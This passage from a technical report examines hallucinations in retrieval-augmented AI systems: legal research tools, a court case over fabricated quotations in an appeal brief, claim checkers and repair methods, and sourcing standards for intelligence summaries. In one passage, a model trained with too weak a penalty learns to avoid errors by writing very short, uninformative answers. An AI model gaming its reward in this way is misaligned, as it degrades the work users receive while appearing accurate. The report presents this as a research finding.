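Magesh and colleagues offer answer length as one reason for Westlaw's result. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law, and a longer answer makes more claims that can be false. The earlier formula for answer-level rates shows how much this could matter. If errors were independent and equally frequent per word, answers of Westlaw's length would raise Lexis's rate among complete answers from 21% to

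$$1 - (1 - 0.206)^{350/219} \approx 31\%$$

Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length would explain a little under half of the difference. Length does not explain Practical Law's rate, which was the highest of the three among complete answers even though its answers were the shortest.

Long answers also take longer to verify, because, as Magesh and colleagues note, users have to check each proposition and citation separately. The answers from the tool with the most errors therefore also took the longest to verify.

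### What has happened since

The rates describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in late April, just after the researchers finished testing the first, and said that it fixed many of the problems they noted. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer, points out that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. The language models behind legal tools have also improved greatly. The measured rates of 17% and 33% are therefore not reliable estimates for products on sale today.

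*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) still cites the study for an error rate of roughly one query in six. That was correct for two of the three tools in 2024, but Westlaw's rate was twice as high. The 2026 paper analyses hallucinations claim by claim and observes that they can vary substantially with the type of legal question.

Most newer evaluations have measured something other than the tools' error rates. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced more. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the students could correct a tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the trial does not give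 an error rate for the tool's own answers.

In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a report comparing three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and practising lawyers on legal research. All four AI products scored higher overall than the lawyers. The specialised tools had little or no advantage over ChatGPT in accuracy, but they had better sources. The report did not include Westlaw's or Lexis's tools, so it can't show whether they have improved.

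Vendors have added more ambitious features, such as AI surveys of the law in all fifty American states, which LexisNexis advertises as doing in minutes what used to take weeks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examines these surveys and found few technical details about how the commercial versions work. A survey can omit a state's statute, and a reader will not discover the omission by checking the citations it does include.

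*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the research on legal AI and finds that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly. The studies it surveys measure different tasks, from hallucinations in general chatbots to law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and each covers particular tools at one point in time. Private testing has not solved this problem either. Stanford HAI reports that Paul Weiss, a large New York law firm, tested one product for nearly a year and a half but did not develop hard metrics because checking the output took so much work.

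Users' accounts suggest that the old errors persisted into 2025. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one lawyer said that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support the principle they are cited for. The lawyer recalled asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and getting a plausible answer about a split between courts, which cited a case that did not say what the tool claimed. This is one person's experience, not a measured error rate, but it matches the kind of error that Magesh and colleagues found.

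### An appeal drafted with CoCounsel

By the time of *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, over four hundred court cases worldwide had involved citations or statutes fabricated by AI tools. Most of the reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. Retrieval probably explains part of this difference, though chatbots also have far more users. Such reports also overrepresent invented cases, because a misstatement of a real case's holding can go unnoticed unless somebody reads the case.

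The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns two briefs by Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky whose client was challenging a longer sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the cited sources, they found that three quotations, attributed to two earlier decisions and to the commentary on the sentencing guidelines, did not appear in them. The sources were real, but the judges could not find the quoted words there or similar language in any other relevant authority.

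The brief also misreported both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The court did set aside an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but it did so because of how the trial court had counted the participants, an issue that had no bearing on Howe's case. The brief added an invented quotation that there was no evidence the defendant had directed anyone, but the defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

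Howe told the court that a staff member had uploaded district court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. He conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly verified the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, referred him for possible discipline and ordered new briefs, which further delayed his client's appeal.

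The ruling is evidence about only one lawyer's use of one product. The Sixth Circuit relied on Howe's admission and did not test CoCounsel. A drafting tool that works from uploaded files may also behave differently from the research tools in the 2024 study. The judges still cited that study when they warned that technology from trusted legal providers can also produce inaccuracies. They held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe.

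Exact matching would have caught the three quotations, but not the claim about *Washington*. That case exists, concerns the same sentencing rule and discusses the same kind of increase, so a person or another system had to read the decision to find that the court had upheld the increase.

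## Checking, repairing and withholding unsupported claims

The Sixth Circuit judges found the misreported decision in Howe's brief by reading the case it cited. A RAG system can automate some of this checking by having a second model compare each claim with the retrieved passages before anyone sees the answer. If a claim fails, the system can delete it, rewrite it or decline to answer. Developers can also train the model to make fewer unsupported claims. All of these methods remove errors, but most also lose some sound content.

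### Checking each claim against the passages

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, built a checker small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It takes a document and a claim, labels the claim as grounded or hallucinated, and writes a justification that cites parts of the document. They trained it without any human labels:

1. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite 86,024 web pages in various styles and write one claim about each. Half the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the page, and a quarter added something the page did not mention.
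2. A large model and a very small one each labelled every claim and justified the label. The researchers assumed that the large model's response was the better one.
3. They discarded a pair of responses if the large model's label was wrong, or if either of two other models preferred the small model's response.
4. They trained Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to favour the large model's response in the remaining 75,360 pairs.

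The scores here are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Random guessing scores 50%. HalluGuard scored 84.0% on claims from *RAGTruth* and 75.7% across 11 datasets, close to GPT-4o's 75.9%. But Qwen3 4B, the model HalluGuard was trained from, already scored 83.7% and 73.8%, so the training hardly improved its verdicts on RAG answers. On one dataset, ExpertQA, no model in the comparison exceeded 61%.

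Other checkers look only at the details most likely to be wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract the names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and find the best-matching text in the passages for each. They then score the match on wording, meaning and numbers. If $N(s)$ is the set of numbers in the answer's phrase and $N(e)$ the set in the evidence, the last score is

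$$\text{Con} = \frac{|N(s) \cap N(e)|}{|N(s) \cup N(e)|}$$

Claim 5 in the depot summary gives eight trucks where report B gives six, so the two sets have nothing in common and the score is 0. Claim 3 would be harder to catch, because "fuel trucks" appears word for word in report A and the error is in "have arrived".

The method also repeats the scoring after small changes to the text, such as removing punctuation or the best-matching evidence, and treats a match as suspicious if its score drops sharply. A coincidental match should fail this test, but so might a true fact that appears in only one report. Jia and colleagues used the scores to train models to reproduce an answer while marking its unsupported details. The trained models' AUC, averaged over three datasets, ranged from 0.80 for Llama 2 7B to 0.88 for Llama 2 13B. These AUCs are for whole answers, so the imbalance between tasks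 in *RAGTruth* may have inflated them, as it did for ReDeEP.

Bouke's method measures how much less probable a sentence becomes without the passages, and it needs no trained checker. He compared it with other methods on the same *RAGTruth* sentences and estimated how much computation each one needs. MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

| Method | AUC | Billions of operations per sentence |
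|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 0.717 | 429 |
| Context sensitivity with extra features, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 0.773 | 17,897 |
| MiniCheck, reading the full context | 0.831 | 717 |
| Judge model with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 20,376 |

MiniCheck came close to the judge model's accuracy with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. Context sensitivity is therefore most useful where no trained checker suits the language or subject. It can also identify the passage a sentence seems to depend on. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the identified passage fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

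### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and a checker flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, about the same as HalluGuard's on *RAGTruth*.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All claims | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

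Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, because there are 19 sound claims for every unsupported one. If the system deletes every flagged claim, 10 of the remaining 865 are unsupported, and the claim-level rate falls from 5% to 1.2%. The deletions also remove 95 sound claims, a tenth of the total.

If each summary originally has 20 claims and errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim falls from 64% to 18%.

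When the writing model is more accurate, each flag is less likely to be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag 8 of them and 99 sound claims, so 93% of its flags would be false alarms. Deleting every flagged claim would then remove about 12 sound claims for each unsupported one, compared with about 2 before.

### Deleting, quoting or rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of acting on flags.

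1. A detector based on Llama 2 13B read 2,700 answers from *RAGTruth* with their sources and flagged 916. Human annotators had marked errors in 740 of these. They had also marked errors in 203 answers that the detector missed, and the system never repaired those.
2. A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims.
3. Qwen2.5 32B estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. It put 3,014 claims below 50%, and these went to repair.
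4. The researchers applied three repairs to the same claims. Deletion simply drops the claim. Extractive repair replaces it with the source fragment that overlaps with it most, or deletes it if the fragment fails a check. Generative repair has a smaller model rewrite the claim, then tries a source fragment if the rewrite fails, and deletes the claim if both fail.

The check on replacements rejects any that contain numbers, dates or names absent from the source, then estimates again whether the source supports the remaining ones.

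In one case, the answer gave the date of a woman's arrest and said she could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both claims, while the other two repairs removed only the date.

Three judge models then checked the answers for unsupported content. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each judge found any. A few values were calculated from the reported differences.

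| | Unrepaired | Deletion | Extractive repair | Generative repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judge: Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Average share of text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |

Generative repair cut the rate by 28.4 percentage points as measured by Qwen, 20.9 by Llama and 1.5 by Gemma. Qwen's figure is unsurprisingly the largest, because Qwen2.5 32B had also selected which claims to repair and which replacements to accept. None of the judges was reliable on individual answers. Of the 176 flagged answers that human annotators had found clean, Qwen passed 26%, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%.

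All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage. Deletion left the least unsupported content and rewriting the most, although the difference between extractive and generative repair in Llama's judgments could be due to chance. Part of this order follows almost automatically from length, since a shorter answer has fewer claims that can fail. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more of the answer.

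The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to the text that humans had annotated. Qwen flagged 2,584 of these, including 86% of the unsupported ones, but the annotators had not marked 1,549 (60%) of the flagged claims. Deleting all the flagged claims would have reduced the unsupported share from 17.4% to 3.9%, but it would also have removed 27% of the sound claims. That false-alarm rate is nearly three times the rate in the invented example. With a flagging threshold of 10% instead of 50%, Qwen would have caught 79% of the unsupported claims, and most of the flags would still have been false alarms.

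The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text on average. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators had missed, but this is unknown because nobody rated the repaired answers for usefulness or completeness.

Replacement text can pass every check and still not fit the answer. In one study, an answer described a restaurant's ambience as classy and casual, and extractive repair replaced this with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supported that sentence, but the check did not test whether it was about the same subject as the claim. The study's measure of retained text counted the replacement as kept content.

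Rewriting correct claims can introduce errors. *RAC* (2024), a correction method, first compares each statement with the retrieved documents and then corrects only those it judges false, which reduces the number of new errors.

### Primer's RAG-Verification

Primer, a company that sells AI software to the US government, describes its repair system, RAG-Verification (RAG-V), in Bohannon's white paper *A foundation for trustworthy AI in Army intelligence and operations*. A language model splits the answer into claims and checks whether the cited sources support each one, giving a yes or no and an explanation. If a claim fails, the model rewrites only the sentence that contains it, and then the whole answer is checked again. Primer reports that most errors need one rewrite and that the most it has seen is six.

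Bohannon rejects deleting flagged claims because it leaves answers incomplete and can change the meaning of a paragraph. For example, if a checker wrongly flags and deletes "Fuel convoys are exempt", the previous sentence about the compulsory route will seem to apply to fuel convoys too.

Primer counts any factual inconsistency between an answer and its cited sources as an error, even if the answer is true. A "hard fail" changes what the source claims, for instance by swapping which side's special forces assisted the other. A "soft fail" adds information from the model's memory, such as the fact that the FSB is Russia's federal security service. This strict definition suits files on subjects that the model knows little about.

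Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) gives a different example of a soft fail, in which an answer identifies the SBS as Ukraine's special forces. The article calls this a correct inference, but the SBS is Britain's Special Boat Service. According to a footnote, Primer planted a factual inconsistency somewhere in the article, so the mistake may be deliberate. Either way, the example shows how easily an unsupported addition can be mistaken for background knowledge.

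Primer's claims about the results vary widely, but all start from an error rate of 5% to 10% for ordinary RAG with 2024 models.

- In July 2024, Primer said it corrected around 95% of inaccuracies at the first attempt and showed users any error it could not correct.
- *Hard vs. soft RAG fails*, dated September 2024, claims a reduction by half.
- Ceder (2024), in *Primer AI introduces ‘near-zero hallucination’ update to AI platform*, quoted the company's chief executive in October as saying that the rate had fallen from 10% to 0.3%. Primer also claimed to catch over 99% of errors, but a fall from 10% to 0.3% removes only 97%.
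- The white paper gives 0.1%.

If the starting error rate is 10%, these claims imply remaining error rates from 5% down to 0.1%, a fifty-fold range. The white paper doesn't specify whether its rate counts claims or answers, and it includes no test data. Primer later added an editor's note to its copy of Ceder's article, saying it had moved away from citing specific percentages.

No independent test of RAG-V appears to have been published. Primer's *RAG-V* says the company built its own scoring system, tested its software against it and would publish a paper. The Breaking Defense (2024) article on the product was a sponsored post. To reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.1%, a system has to find and correct 99 of every 100 errors. The verifier in the repair study found 86% of the errors, and only by also flagging more than a quarter of the sound claims.

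A company that measures its results with the same checker it uses for repairs will also overestimate them. In the example with 1,000 claims, the checker would report no errors after the deletions, although 10 remain. Repeated rewriting can make the overestimate worse, because it stops as soon as the checker accepts a sentence, even if the model has only reworded the error in a way that the checker misses.

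### Rewarding answers without errors

Training can reduce unsupported claims without adding a check to every answer. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a method they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. The model wrote several answers, and a larger model compared each complete answer with relevant extracts from the pages. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the larger model found no contradiction with the extracts and 0 otherwise.

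The training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer with reward $r$ gets the weight

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If two of eight answers earn the reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve its other skills. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to avoid errors by writing very short, uninformative answers.

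With a suitable penalty, the share of unsupported claims in long answers by Qwen3 8B fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. It would be hard to be this selective by deleting flagged claims afterwards.

The model also learned to abstain. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the reported rates for PopQA, a set of short factual questions, imply these results per 1,000 questions:

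| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| After training | 180 | 268 | 552 |

The model gave 24 fewer right answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

These results do not carry over directly to RAG because the models answered from memory, and the web pages served only to score their answers during training. The reward also ignored details that the pages did not mention. A RAG developer would need to put the passages in the prompt and reward claims that the passages support. Otherwise, the model could learn to add harmless-sounding details that the passages do not contradict. The method requires access to the model's weights, and scoring the answers took eight high-end processors even with the faster whole-answer check. After training, more than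 a third of the claims in long answers were still unsupported.

### Abstaining and quoting

Mohammadi's pilot showed that a one-sentence instruction can also get a system to abstain, without retraining. When withholding the whole answer would lose too much, the system can abstain on a single claim. Deleting claim 3 from the depot summary leaves no sign that the question of the fuel came up. Replacing it with "The reports do not establish whether the fuel trucks have arrived" is more useful, because the analyst then knows what to look for next.

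The stricter alternative is to allow only quotations, which a program can confirm by exact matching. But the system then can't combine facts. It could print extracts from reports A and B, but not compare them or add up the convoys in twelve reports.

The only available measurement of how well quotation works comes from the extractive repairs by Mulakkayala and colleagues, which replaced faulty claims with source fragments rather than building whole answers from extracts. Their system found an acceptable fragment for only 766 of the 3,014 claims and deleted the rest. Judges found more unsupported content in these answers than in answers repaired by deletion alone, even though the substituted text came from the source. Some fragments may have been misleading in their new context, for example if "she" now seemed to refer to somebody else, and the judges probably flagged some supported text by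 mistake.

### The time human checking takes

Bouke recommends using his detector to decide which sentences a person should review first. He warns against using it as a silent filter, because it could suppress correct statements. If people check the flagged claims in the earlier example and delete only the unsupported ones, all 950 sound claims remain and the unsupported share falls to 1.0%.

None of these studies measured how long people take to check claims. Primer gives times only for its software, which took more than a minute per check as a prototype and about four seconds by July 2024. Paul Weiss's experience testing a legal tool suggests that human checking is slow.

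The earlier assumption of five minutes per check at least shows how the costs compare:

| Claims that a person checks | Hours | Unsupported claims found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 135 flagged | 11 | 40 | 17 minutes |
| The 865 not flagged | 72 | 10 | 7 hours |
| All 1,000 | 83 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

A checker makes the first 40 errors quick to find, but finding the last 10 still takes 72 hours of work. Few organisations would pay for that, though they might if a single error could be disastrous. Showing the relevant passage beside each flag should shorten the review, provided it is the right one.

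Finding out how many errors the checker misses requires checking some of the claims it didn't flag. A random sample of 100 of the 865 unflagged claims would contain about one unsupported claim on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. Finding no unsupported claims in a sample that small therefore doesn't show that the checker works.

### What a perfect check would miss

Even a perfect checker would establish only that the answer follows from the passages, so it would pass claims based on the superseded route order or on the report with the mistyped capacity.

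A source can also be accurate in every sentence and still be poor evidence. *VERIRAG* (2025), a method for auditing scientific studies, addresses selective reporting and p-hacking (trying many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). According to the paper, existing RAG systems often can't detect these problems because they lack formal standards for judging a study. If a researcher ran 20 analyses and published only the one with a significant result, the published study could still fully support a summary of that result.

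A checker misses omissions because it starts from the claims in the answer. Suppose the passages describe six attacks on convoys and the summary describes four of them correctly. All the summary's claims are supported, but the analyst still misjudges the danger. To catch this, the system would have to split the passages into claims and look for each one in the answer. It would then need a way to decide which missing claims matter, since a summary has to leave out most of what the passages say.

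A checker that reads only the retrieved passages also cannot take into account documents that the search missed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method. Claim 1 in the depot summary would therefore pass even if the search had missed a later withdrawal. A separate search during checking might find the withdrawal, especially if it looks for evidence against the claim. *VERIRAG* describes an earlier system, RAFTS, that uses retrieved evidence to generate arguments for and against a claim. But checking cannot reveal the withdrawal if it is in a collection that the system cannot search.

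## Why retrieval alone does not ground an intelligence summary

Intelligence files are especially hard to summarise from retrieved passages, because reports repeat one another, relay claims from people with their own motives, and may stay in the collection after an agency has withdrawn them. A summary can agree with every retrieved passage and still be wrong about what the whole file shows.

### What the sourcing rules require

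The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for finished analysis in two directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, covers the reasoning, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the citations. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the standards to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a law requiring proper analytic methods.

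Under Directive 203, analysts describe the quality of their sources, state how likely their judgements are, explain why those judgements are uncertain, and separate reported information from their own assumptions and conclusions. ODNI also expects them to use all available relevant information and identify critical gaps.

Directive 206 requires a citation whenever a judgement depends on a source. The citation should lead to the most original source with the information in usable form, so an analyst who learns of an event from a summary should look for the report behind it. When a source's quality matters to a judgement, ODNI requires a short description of the source, which can cover the age of its information, its access and motives, and possible deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or conflict with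 each other.

A retrieved passage can supply only part of this.

| Requirement | What the passage can supply | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Most original source | The text and number of one report | Whether that report repeats another |
| Quality and currency of the source | A description, if the passage includes it | Later corrections and withdrawals |
| Corroboration and conflict | Nothing beyond its own account | Whether the sources are independent, and what the search missed |
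| Uncertainty | The hedges in the report | The likelihood on all the evidence |
| Reporting kept apart from judgement | The reported words | Labels for the summary's own assumptions and conclusions |
| Gaps in the information | Little or nothing | What nobody collected or the user cannot open |

Even the description of the source can go missing if the system splits the report between the description and the claim.

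Directive 206 applies to products that agencies designate and send to outside readers, so an answer on an analyst's screen does not have to meet it. But an analyst who pastes the answer into such a product must meet all of the directive's requirements. Under Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI. Where relevant, agencies must design their AI so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206, and must keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable. Tracing an answer back to its inputs is useful, but it cannot reveal a report that the search never returned.

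Citing the AI tool does not solve the problem either. The citation identifies where the analyst got the text, but the reader still needs the original report. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information, which also covers the output of generative AI. These rules may change, because ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes all three directives and carries a note that intelligence policies are under review.

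### Three reports and one source

In an invented case, an analyst asks whether the 4th Battalion has moved to a river crossing. The file holds three relevant reports.

1. Report 1, from 3 March, relays a source's claim that the battalion has moved to the crossing.
2. Report 2, from 5 March, comes from a different office and states that the battalion has moved to the crossing. Its author took this from report 1.
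3. Report 3, from 9 March, withdraws report 1 because the source had misidentified the unit. It gives the serial number of report 1 but doesn't mention the battalion or the crossing by name.

The system keeps reports 1 and 2, which closely match the question. Report 3 ranks far below them because it shares hardly any content with the question. The model writes "Two reports confirm that the 4th Battalion has moved to the crossing" and cites both.

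A checker then compares the sentence with the two passages and passes it, because both contain the claim that the battalion has moved. A strict judge might object to "confirm", since report 1 only relays what a source claimed. But "Two reports state that the battalion has moved" would be literally true and mislead the reader in the same way. In the full file, the only evidence for the move is one source's report, which the agency has withdrawn.

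Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If $M$ means that the battalion has moved, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the first two reports, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid r_1, r_2)}{P(\neg M \mid r_1, r_2)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)} \cdot \frac{P(r_1 \mid M)}{P(r_1 \mid \neg M)} \cdot \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1, M)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1, \neg M)}$$

Suppose the analyst puts the chance that the battalion has moved at 25% (odds of 1 to 3), and the source is four times as likely to report a move if there has been one as if there has not. Report 1 raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. An independent second report of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 3, or 84%. But report 2 was copied from report 1 and would have been whether or not the battalion had moved, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 3.

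| View of the file | Chance of a move | Matching term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports | 84% | Very likely |
| One report and a copy | 57% | Likely |
| One report, later withdrawn | 25% | Unlikely |

The last row assumes that the withdrawal simply cancels the report. If the source had lied on purpose, the analyst might go below 25%.

Keeping ten passages instead of two would not help if report 3 ranks fortieth. Removing near-duplicates would stop the system from counting report 2, but it could also discard an independent report that happened to use the same words. Before the model writes anything, the system could instead run an exact search for the serial number of every cited report. This would work better because report 3 contains the number of report 1.

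Finding the copy is harder. If report 2 names report 1 as its source, a program can record the link and treat the two as one source. If report 2 doesn't name its source, even a person who reads all three reports cannot be sure where it came from and would have to ask the office that wrote it.

McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, gives an example of what an AI tool would have to do to meet Directive 203. If a surveillance team watches a suspect's car and a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its earlier findings. A RAG system could account for the correction when answering a new question if its search returned the later report, but a summary that an analyst had already sent would not change.

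### Claims that turn into facts

In the battalion case, the attribution was lost before the model read anything. Report 1 attributes the move to a source, but the human author of report 2 dropped that attribution. A model that copies report 2 word for word is faithful to it but still presents an unproven claim as fact. The rule to cite the most original source would lead the analyst back to report 1, where the word "claims" still appears.

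A summary can also add interpretation to observations. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team records that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. Summarising this as driving "evasively" attributes a motive to him, though a lost or drunk driver might do the same things. McMahon wants the tool to list the observed acts first. It could then suggest counter-surveillance as a possible explanation and cite a document that defines such behaviour, so the analyst can read the definition and accept or reject the explanation.

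Retrieved reports can also conflict. Suppose one report puts 40 vehicles at the crossing and another puts 10. A summary that gives "about 25" matches neither, and a check on numbers should catch it. "Vehicles are at the crossing" agrees with both reports and passes any check for support, but it hides the disagreement. Scoring a system on support alone therefore favors vague wording. The difference between the counts might even be the most useful fact in the file, for instance if the lower count came two days earlier and the force is growing.

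Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, but a checker that tests only the answer's claims cannot enforce this.

### Empty searches and closed files

The search may also return nothing about a move. It is then fair to write "The reports retrieved do not mention a move", but "The battalion has not moved" is a claim about the world that a lack of reports does not establish. Perplexity made this mistake when it found nothing on the subject on a Georgian broadcaster's website and treated that as a denial.

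Silence can be real evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the analyst was to see a report if the move had happened. That requires someone to have collected the information, the analyst to have permission to open the report, and the search to return it. If these have probabilities $c$, $a$ and $s$, each given the steps before it, and nobody files false reports, then

$$P(M \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{P(M)\,(1 - c\,a\,s)}{P(M)\,(1 - c\,a\,s) + P(\neg M)}$$

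If the chance of a move is 50%, $c$ is 40%, $a$ is 75% and $s$ is 80%, the analyst would see a report of a real move only 24% of the time. An empty search would then lower the chance of a move only to 43%. If the agency watched the only road constantly and the analyst would see a report of a real move 95% of the time, the same empty search would lower the chance of a move to about 5%. The retrieved passages look the same in both situations and don't give the model the value of $c$, $a$ or $s$.

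Access restrictions are a larger problem in intelligence than in most companies. A search normally covers only what the user may open. Suppose report 3 withdraws an earlier claim, but the agency restricts the report because the withdrawal would reveal something about the source. An analyst who can open only reports 1 and 2 then gets a confident wrong answer, while a colleague with wider access could get the right one. A notice that a restricted report exists might help the first analyst, but it could also reveal a secret.

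Giving the model every document could also limit who can read its summaries. If an AI system could reasonably reveal the classified data it has processed, Directive 505 by default applies the highest classification and tightest controls found in that data to its output, even if the output contains nothing sensitive. Staff can choose different markings where classification guidance allows it. ODNI asks agencies to follow a "responsibility to provide" when they give AI access to data, but keeps the existing exemptions that allow them to hide documents from searches.

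### Judgements that no document contains

Policymakers often want a conclusion that isn't in any report. Suppose one report records that a battalion has cancelled leave, another that it has received fuel, and a third that engineers have strengthened a bridge on its route. An analyst may judge from these that the battalion will probably move within a week. A strict checker would flag that judgment as unsupported, although it may be the most valuable sentence in the summary, while a lenient checker might pass it without testing whether the same signs would precede an exercise.

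A system that includes only supported claims produces a digest of reports. That can be useful, but somebody still has to do the analysis. Directive 203 allows inference as long as the analyst labels it as a judgement, explains the uncertainty and states any assumption the argument depends on. Analysts should also consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their minds.

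McMahon suggests instructing the tool to present the information, its assumptions and its judgements separately. He thinks AI tools may well be able to meet the standards, but he sets out requirements without reporting a test of them. A model can follow this format and still label a sentence as an assumption when the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Similarly, a program could enforce ODNI's ban on combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, but it could not check whether "likely" was the right word.

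### The NSA's research on retrieval

*AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the National Security Agency (NSA) research journal The Next Wave, includes a detailed study of RAG for intelligence analysis. Researchers from the NSA and partner institutions compared search methods on public data, using about 11 million web pages and 120 questions such as "dog age by teeth". They split the pages into more than 113 million overlapping segments of ten sentences each.

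GPT-4o wrote a summary from each method's 20 best segments. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B then judged pairs of summaries. Both judges favoured whichever summary came first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the judge chose the same summary twice. In GPT-4o's judgement, vector search beat keyword search on 56 questions and lost on 22, with 42 ties. Mixtral's result was almost the same. Shuffling the same 20 segments made no clear difference.

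These results show that better search leads to better summaries, at least as scored by two models. They do not address the battalion case, because the test rewards relevance and reports 1 and 2 are both relevant. A search that returned only those two would have perfect precision and find two-thirds of the relevant reports, but it would miss the one that changes the answer. The researchers also added a step that removes redundant segments, which might have dropped report 2 but would have left report 1 in the prompt without its withdrawal.

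They also built two prototypes. One classified government documents line by line and cited the guidance it applied. The other answered questions about a large set of documents. It did well when one document contained the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver, but had more trouble with requests that needed the whole collection, such as a list of every product mentioned. Splitting the documents into batches could cause further errors. If one batch links person A to person B and another links B to person C, the model may never connect A with C.

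To detect hallucinations, the NSA researchers extract names and relationships from the source documents and from the summary, which gives a list of assertions for each. They compare the lists in two ways:

- A model turns an assertion from one text into a question, and a model answers it from the other text. If the answers match, the texts agree on that point.
- A model converts every assertion into a vector. An assertion with no close neighbour in the other text may be a hallucination, or may be something the summary left out.

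A prototype display, which so far relies only on the vectors, uses green for direct matches, purple for matches in meaning, and yellow for assertions it cannot attribute. Because the comparison runs in both directions, it can also reveal omissions, though the analyst still has to decide which ones matter.

In the battalion case, the assertion that the unit has moved would match both reports. The display could then show the analyst two separate source links, making the false corroboration look stronger. The Next Wave does not report what share of hallucinations the method catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

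### A trial on a defence bill

*Talk to the NDAA* (Garrison, Fisher and Berge, 2024) reports quantitative results for RAG, though on legislation rather than intelligence. The researchers work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. They tested RAG on the Senate's draft of the 2024 defence authorisation bill, putting eight questions to GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Each model answered every question under 24 combinations of passage length and number of passages, for a total of 192 answers per model. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was faithful to the retrieved text and relevant to the question.

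| Model | Faithful to the passages | Relevant to the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 45% |

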